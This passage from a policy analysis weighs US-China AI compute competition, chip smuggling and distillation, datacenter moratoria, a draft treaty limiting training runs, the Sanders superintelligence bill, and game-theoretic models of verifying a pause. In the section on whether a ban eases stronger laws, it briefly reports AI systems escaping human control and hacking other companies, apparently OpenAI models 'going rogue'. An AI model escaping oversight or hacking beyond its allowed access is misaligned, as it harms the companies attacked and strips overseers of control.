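China's growth therefore depends heavily on foreign hardware. The Institute for Progress expects American-designed chips to provide about 65 percent of its compute in 2027. Chinese companies get them in several ways:

- They buy some legally. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licenses for Nvidia's H200, under a rule that could allow up to a million sales, according to Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). Beijing then told its companies to hold off, to protect Chinese chipmakers. The companies also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the export limits, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.
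- Smugglers bring in others. Epoch AI puts the total through 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's compute at the time.
- They rent chips abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months.

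On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department restricted chip rentals to Chinese companies. Suppliers now need a license to ship chips to any foreign datacenter that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Rented chips make up about a fifth of China's compute, but about a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. That third equals roughly 1.2 million H100s, about as much compute as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk thinks the rule could slow China considerably but doubts that the department will enforce it.

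Chinese executives already expect a shortage of compute. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told analysts that the company would train its Hunyuan models more slowly and delay updates. Alibaba's Eddie Wu said that his company's shortage could get worse over the next two years. Both companies have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, according to Hindustan Times. Smaller developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai are in a worse position because they have no other profitable business to support them.

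An American ban could ease this shortage by diverting chips to China. Under the narrow ban, Nvidia would have fewer American sites to supply and more reason to lobby for sales to China. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100, so a shipment of that size would cut an eightfold American lead to fivefold. The Sanders bill would instead stop such sales through its export clause.

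### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models are closer in capability to American ones than the difference in compute suggests. They have trailed American models by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's capability index, ranging from 4 to 14 months. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Epoch AI has estimated the lag for open-weight models at about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

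Some comparisons make the gap look even smaller. Business Today (2026) reported Stanford University's conclusion that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 percent ahead in March. That percentage comes from a ranking in which people choose between two models' answers. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) lists the scores as 1,503 for the American model and 1,464 for the best Chinese one. On this scale, a 39-point difference means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. But people may barely notice a difference on everyday questions even if one model is much better at research or hacking. American and British officials found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model released in July 2026, was well behind the newest American models on cyber tasks.

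The seven-month lag measures how long Chinese developers take to match an American model that already exists. They might be much slower if they had to go first, so China wouldn't necessarily build superintelligence seven months after the United States stopped.

### What Chinese developers take from American ones

Chinese developers stay close to American ones partly through distillation, which means training their models on the answers of American models. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude models in three months.

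The Institute for Progress estimates that if compute alone determined the gap, a sixteenfold American lead in compute would put China about 13 months behind. The actual gap is about six and a half months, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation. That gain is worth about as much to China as having four times as many chips, which would reduce the American lead in compute from 16x to 4x, or by half on a logarithmic scale.

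This estimate may overstate the effect of distillation, since anything else that made Chinese developers more efficient would also narrow the gap. In written testimony to the House committee on competition with China, Kyle Chan described several Chinese advances in algorithms. DeepSeek developed a way to reduce the compute and memory that a Transformer needs, which Z.ai and others have adopted, and Moonshot AI found a more efficient way for models to handle very long texts. But Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that Chinese models are no more compute-efficient than American ones, and that most claims otherwise come from miscounting chips.

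Some of the strongest statements about distillation come from companies with a stake in the issue. Anthropic attributes how close China is to the US in AI to loopholes in export controls and large-scale copying of American models. It would benefit commercially if the US government closed the loopholes and stopped the copying.

Chinese developers also learn from American papers and products. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute, according to Epoch AI.

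Developers that follow the leader save a lot of compute. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that paid for the final training runs of the models it released, according to Epoch AI. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A competitor that knew exactly what had worked might need only a tenth as much compute, but no competitor learns everything, so the real saving is smaller.

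An American slowdown would help Chinese developers catch up but make it harder for them to pull ahead. While they were behind, they would be catching up with American companies that were advancing more slowly, and they could keep distilling the models those companies already offered. Once they caught up, they would have fewer new American models and methods to copy and would have to pay for more failed experiments themselves. They would probably still make progress, since they have strong researchers and publish many of their own methods. American companies could also copy Chinese advances, especially from open-weight models.

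China would find it harder to stop relying on American chips. The software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, so Chinese developers will probably prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, according to Epoch AI. They can train on Chinese chips, but at a higher cost. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. If that is true, Chinese chips work well enough for large training runs, and the main obstacle is supply.

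China's position should improve with time. The AI Futures Project expects the United States to stay ahead if superintelligence arrives this decade, but thinks China would be in a strong position in the 2030s, when it might no longer need foreign chips. Strict controls on chipmaking equipment could delay that independence until the late 2030s, according to the project's *Why America Wins*. This is a problem for supporters of a unilateral ban who want a long delay. In the project's model of a freeze from the start of 2027, superintelligence moves from 2031 to after 2044, and by then China might have more compute than the United States.

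### How Beijing might respond

Some opponents of a ban expect China to take advantage of an American pause. Lacalle thinks Beijing would be "delighted" to supply the countries that could no longer buy American chips. Leahy and Alfour predict only that China would have no reason to stop developing more powerful AI.

There is good evidence that China would continue. Its new five-year plan calls for 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure, according to Lacalle, and Chinese leaders called for more computing infrastructure at a meeting in April 2026. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes AI as central to the Communist Party's view of its competition with the United States. But China adopted these policies while the United States was building as fast as it could, so they don't show that an American ban would make China speed up. Shortages of memory and advanced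 chipmaking machines would also make it hard for China to speed up, however much its government spent.

Others think China might be willing to slow down too. Astral Codex Ten points out that Chinese officials and researchers are also debating whether they can prioritize safety without losing to the United States. If the US government took the danger seriously, people in China who favor caution might gain influence.

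Beijing also seems less focused on superintelligence than the American companies. Chinese leaders mostly want AI to strengthen the economy and the military, according to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025). Astral Codex Ten describes their strategy as "fast follow", staying a year or two behind the best American models while using AI more widely in factories, robots and weapons. That account comes mostly from private conversations, so it is hard to check. But Beijing's reluctance to accept H200 chips supports it, because a government racing to build superintelligence would probably want every good chip it could get.

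Even if China has little interest in superintelligence, it might refuse to limit datacenters, which it also wants for ordinary economic and military uses. It could decide to take the lead if the United States stopped. If Congress passed a ban because voters were angry about electricity bills, Chinese leaders would have little reason to see it as a warning about superintelligence. They might take the Sanders bill's export clause as one more sanction. An offer to stop if China stopped would test their intentions better, but that would require a treaty.

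On present evidence, the likeliest response is that China would keep building about as fast as its chip supply allowed.

### Other countries

Developers in other countries are less likely than China to build superintelligence first, because they have less compute and depend even more on American chips. The US government could cut off the chips for G42's campus in Abu Dhabi, for example. Leahy and Alfour mention two prominent researchers who have started companies abroad, Yann LeCun in France and OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever in Israel, although Sutskever's company also has an office in California. Talented founders could matter a great deal if superintelligence needs a new idea more than it needs compute, but they would still need hardware to develop it, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI (2026). Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*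 projects that Europe will have only about 2 gigawatts of AI datacenters at the end of 2026 but almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, about as much power as American AI hardware uses now. France would have the largest share. The forecast assumes that developers will complete most of their announced sites, which they have been slow to do so far.

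## Which further measures would close the routes, and whether a ban helps to get them

A construction ban doesn't regulate what companies train in existing datacenters, what their researchers discover, or what other countries build. MIRI, the nonprofit that published Scher's estimate of algorithmic progress, has proposed measures for all three. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that could postpone superintelligence for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

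### Limiting training runs in existing datacenters

The draft treaty would restrict training according to the number of operations it uses:

- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody could use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.
- New runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list.
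- Smaller runs would need no approval.

These limits are very low. Grok 4's training run used about 500 times the maximum compute. New Carlisle would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 34 minutes, on the assumptions used earlier (8-bit numbers and 30 percent utilization). Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms get more capability from each operation.

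To enforce the limits, countries would have 120 days to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared, monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so they would take about two years to reach 10²⁴. A site just under the Sanders bill's 20-megawatt limit could hold the equivalent of roughly 25,000 H100s at Abilene's density, so the bill's hardware test is much too loose to limit training.

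Inspectors would have to distinguish training from inference. One method is to connect the chips with slow cables, because training currently moves much more data between chips than inference does. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the technical readiness of compute limits and site inspections as "high", meaning that no technical hurdles remain. It rates chips that monitor their own use as "low", because no working prototypes exist.

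Limits on training can't remove a dangerous model that already exists. Barnett points out that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest open-weight models fit in about a terabyte of storage, and no country can prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy. The limits would therefore have to start before anyone trained such a model. Until then, companies could keep running existing models and improving the prompts and tools around them.

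### Restricting research

Better algorithms would gradually undermine any limit on compute. If the compute needed for a given capability fell 3x a year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to a single H100 in about two and a half years to keep preventing models of the same capability. At Ho's guess of 10x a year, the limit would have to fall that far in just over a year. Governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

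The draft treaty would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict the development of better AI chips and of methods for training across scattered sites. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Governments would check compliance through interviews with researchers, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research.

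Four months earlier, Barnett and colleagues had suggested that a worldwide halt to AI chip production might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without limits on research. That is optimistic, because even if algorithms improved only 2x a year on the remaining chips, they would be about a thousand times more efficient after ten years. For the delay to last decades, the chip shortage would have to slow research severely, or superintelligence would have to be very far away.

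Limits on research would be hard to enforce. By Barnett's earlier count, researchers could have developed about half of 36 important innovations on a machine with eight H100s, which is below the treaty's 16-chip limit, so inspectors would have to watch people as well as hardware. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and governments might not let foreign inspectors into classified laboratories. If AI systems learned to do the research themselves, tracking people would achieve much less.

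The forbidden research would also be hard to define, since a method that improves a medical model might improve a general one too. Since 1946, American law has treated certain nuclear information as secret from the moment it is created, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates free speech. The government restricted exports of encryption as a munition until 1996, but by then the program PGP had already spread around the world.

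Another objection is that governments could abuse the power to monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but argue that the current race is more dangerous, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

Research limits could help even if people sometimes broke them. If they slowed algorithmic progress from 3x to 1.5x a year, the 16-chip limit would fall to one chip in almost seven years instead of two and a half.

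### Tracking chips and inspecting other countries

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement binding only the United States and China might last a couple of years. They therefore want nearly every country to join an agreement. Countries that stayed out couldn't buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, while members could keep using and producing chips under inspection.

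New chips are fairly easy to track because so few factories make them. To find existing chips, governments would have to combine shipping records, electricity use, intelligence and tips from insiders. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms is an encouraging precedent, since it led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. But countries may refuse to open military datacenters, and Barnett thinks responding to extreme violations might require military force.

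A datacenter ban could make chips easier or harder to track. Barnett recommends keeping chips in a few large sites and renting out access instead of selling them to many small buyers. The narrow ban would make this harder by sending more chips abroad. The Sanders bill's export clause would help, but the bill's 20-megawatt limit might encourage companies to build many small sites.

The table uses Barnett and colleagues' ratings, which cover only technical readiness. "Medium" means that a measure still needs significant work.

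| Route | Measure | Technical readiness | What could still get through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing datacenters | Limits on training runs | High for inspections, low for self-monitoring chips | Models already trained, better tools |
| Better algorithms | Research restrictions | High for tracking researchers, medium for defining banned research | Secret research, research by AI systems |
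| Construction abroad | Chip tracking | High for shipment records, low for chips that report their location | Smuggled and hidden chips |
| Foreign developers | Treaty with inspections | Depends on the measures above | Secret programs, countries that don't join |

### The superintelligence bill

The bill that Sanders and Casar announced in September 2026 would apply to AI systems themselves, regardless of how companies built them. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their official summary of the bill, defines a system as superintelligence if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

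The definition based on human performance is much broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence. A regulator might decide that the best models of 2026 already meet it, and would then have to supervise the destruction of products that people use every day. The definition based on disempowerment is closer to the danger that worries supporters, but nobody can safely test whether a system meets it.

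The summary gives no compute threshold for the bill's temporary pause on advanced AI development, so it's unclear which companies and models the pause would cover. People who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

Within the United States, the bill would do more than a construction ban to close the routes through existing datacenters and better algorithms, because building superintelligence would be illegal even in an old datacenter with a new algorithm. But the summary doesn't mention limits on research, so knowledge could keep accumulating, especially after the pause ended. It also doesn't say whether the law would cover American companies' work abroad. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but foreign developers could continue until their own governments stopped them.

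### A treaty that waits for enough members

Leahy and Alfour want a treaty whose limits take effect only when a "critical mass" of countries has joined. They don't specify how many countries would be enough, or which ones. They also think countries would have a right to defend themselves against any state that pursued superintelligence.

That choice could decide whether the treaty ever took effect. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named countries and still isn't in force. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, needed only 11 members that together accounted for two thirds of consumption of the chemicals it covered. It took effect in 1989, less than two years after countries first signed it.

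An AI treaty could use a similar rule based on compute. The United States has about 72 percent of the world's AI compute and China about 10 percent, so a requirement that members hold 80 percent would let the treaty take effect with only those two countries. It could also take effect without China if enough other countries joined, so the treaty would also have to name China as a required member. Until then, all the routes would stay open, and American companies could keep building during years of negotiation.

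### What would build up during a ban

During a ban, companies could build up a compute overhang by saving money, reserving electricity and ordering equipment for future sites. Their researchers could also develop methods that need larger training runs than existing hardware allows.

The size of this compute overhang depends heavily on whether factories keep making chips. Suppose a ban lasts two years and the stock of chips would have grown 2.6x a year without it. If factories kept to that trend and companies stored every new chip, the companies would own 6.8 times as many chips at the end of the ban as at the start. They still couldn't use them all immediately, because a new American datacenter takes about two years to build. If the factories stopped production, companies would have no new chips when the ban ended and would have to wait for the factories to restart.

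Under the narrow ban, companies would install many of the new chips in existing sites or abroad, so fewer would pile up. Under the Sanders bill, chipmakers would lose most of their customers and would probably cut production. A ban that companies expected to be short might produce the largest stockpile, because they would have reason to keep ordering chips. Nobody has tried any of these policies, so these predictions are conjecture.

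A pause on AI research would create a different kind of overhang, because datacenters could keep growing while research stood still. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a formula for how long a research program would take if it started d months into such a pause:

time = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) × e^(−γd)]

Here Δ is the time the program would have taken at the start of the pause, and γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, and that four times as much compute makes research only twice as fast. A program that would have taken 12 months at the start would then take 7.0 months after a one-year pause and 3.9 months after two years. The two-year pause would delay the result by about 16 months instead of 24. If compute stopped growing during the pause, the program would still take 12 months afterwards, so a two-year pause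 would delay the result by the full 24 months.

### How compute growth shortens the time to catch a cheater

Gan uses a related model to ask how long two rivals could trust each other to pause. The country in second place makes progress through its own research and by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, there is less and less left to learn as the gap closes. The follower's catch-up time is then:

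catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

In this formula, G is the gap in capability when the leader stops, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. Gan starts with figures from the AI Futures Project, in which the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up. These figures imply that the follower initially gets about 80 percent of its progress from the leader.

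The leader would have those 12 months to discover and respond to a secret program that began at the start of the pause. If both countries keep adding chips, a secret program that begins later can move faster, which leaves the leader less time to respond even though the visible gap hasn't changed.

In Gan's main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if the other side catches it and the race resumes. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of discovery reaches about 32 percent, since (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) = 0.32. The less time there is to discover cheating, the more closely the countries have to monitor each other to keep the chance of discovery that high. Eventually the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. In this example, that happens when the required rate is above 0.056 discoveries a month.

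| Months into the pause | Months for a secret program to catch up | Discoveries a month needed to deter cheating | Worth the cost? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents an agreement from starting. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would last only 10.9 months. It would last 25.5 months if both countries also promised to do the same amount of safety research and could verify it.

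The dates depend on payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan chose for illustration. Being overtaken might also matter less than the example assumes. In one run of the model, the follower secretly overtakes the leader during a three-year pause, but the leader restarts and still reaches the final level of capability first. But the minimum monitoring only makes cheating unprofitable on average, and a government that cheated anyway would go undetected about 68 percent of the time.

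Whatever the exact numbers, verification has to get faster or cheaper if compute keeps growing during a pause. The MIRI draft has this problem because it lets members keep producing chips. If both countries froze their compute, the catch-up time would stay at 12 months. An American construction ban could freeze only American compute, so a secret Chinese program would still get faster every month.

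### Whether a ban would make stronger laws easier to pass

Supporters can argue that a construction ban would show that the government is willing to restrain AI companies, which would make further restrictions seem more legitimate. A ban might also weaken opposition to those restrictions. Barnett expects restraint to become harder as investors bet more money on continued AI progress, including through datacenter construction. If a ban prevented some of those investments, fewer people would stand to lose money from stricter laws.

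A little over five months after he introduced the moratorium, Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). This doesn't show that the moratorium helped lead to that call. Sanders already feared superintelligence when he introduced the moratorium, and his Senate office justified the new bill by citing recent cases in which AI systems had escaped human control and hacked other companies.

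Some critics who want superintelligence banned think the moratorium could set their cause back. They worry that people will associate AI safety with left-wing populism and with environmental complaints that the critics consider weak. Opponents could then dismiss later safety bills as more of the same. Some of these critics would be happiest if the bill drew attention to the danger and then failed.

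The Sanders bill makes this concern plausible. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) lists requirements for union labor, prevailing wages and project labor agreements (union contracts that cover a whole construction project). Few Republicans in Congress would support these, even if they feared superintelligence.

So far, however, AI safety hasn't become a one-party cause. In July 2026, four months after Sanders introduced his bill, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government quickly order companies to turn off dangerous AI systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). The act was a response to the OpenAI hacking incident, which may have mattered far more to its sponsors than anything Sanders did. It also shows only that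 two members could cooperate while the moratorium was stalled, and a moratorium that became law might provoke a much stronger reaction.

Voters are less divided over datacenters than Congress is. A majority of Republicans in the September Quinnipiac poll opposed new ones in their communities, Texas's Republican governor paused approvals, and voters passed nearly all of November's local and state restrictions. This is good evidence that restricting datacenters can win votes, but it doesn't show whether a national ban would make those voters more or less willing to support limits on AI itself. Pollsters could test this by describing the moratorium to a random half of respondents before asking everyone about a superintelligence ban.

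Critics also claim that the moratorium would use up political capital. That could be true in Congress, where leaders have limited time and members can take only so many risky votes. But datacenter campaigns bring in people who would never have organized around superintelligence. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### Whether a ban would give away bargaining power

The United States could offer to stop building datacenters if China accepted similar limits. If Congress stopped construction first, China would already have part of what it wanted and might offer less in return. The United States would still have its existing chips and could threaten to resume construction, so China would still have something to gain from a deal.

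China's response would depend on what its leaders want. With Gan's payoffs, a country whose rival has stopped gets 3.2 by continuing and only 2.5 by stopping too, so an American ban would give China no reason to follow. In Carlsmith's stag hunt, each country prefers to stop if it is confident that the other will, so an American ban could help by giving China some of that confidence. Beijing's behavior so far doesn't show which model is closer to the truth.

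Acting alone works better in Gan's simulations than these payoffs suggest. The chance of a catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race, 29 percent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months, and 27 percent if both pause. However, the leader has to stop all capability research and move the computing power to safety work, which neither the narrow ban nor the Sanders bill requires. The result also assumes that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other.

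The Sanders bill's moratorium ends when Congress passes the required domestic laws, whatever China does, so it isn't designed for bargaining. Congress could instead let the president extend or lift the moratorium depending on whether China accepted inspections and similar limits. That would bring the bill closer to Leahy and Alfour's conditional treaty, but it might lose supporters who mainly want lower electricity bills and would object if a Chinese decision allowed construction to resume.
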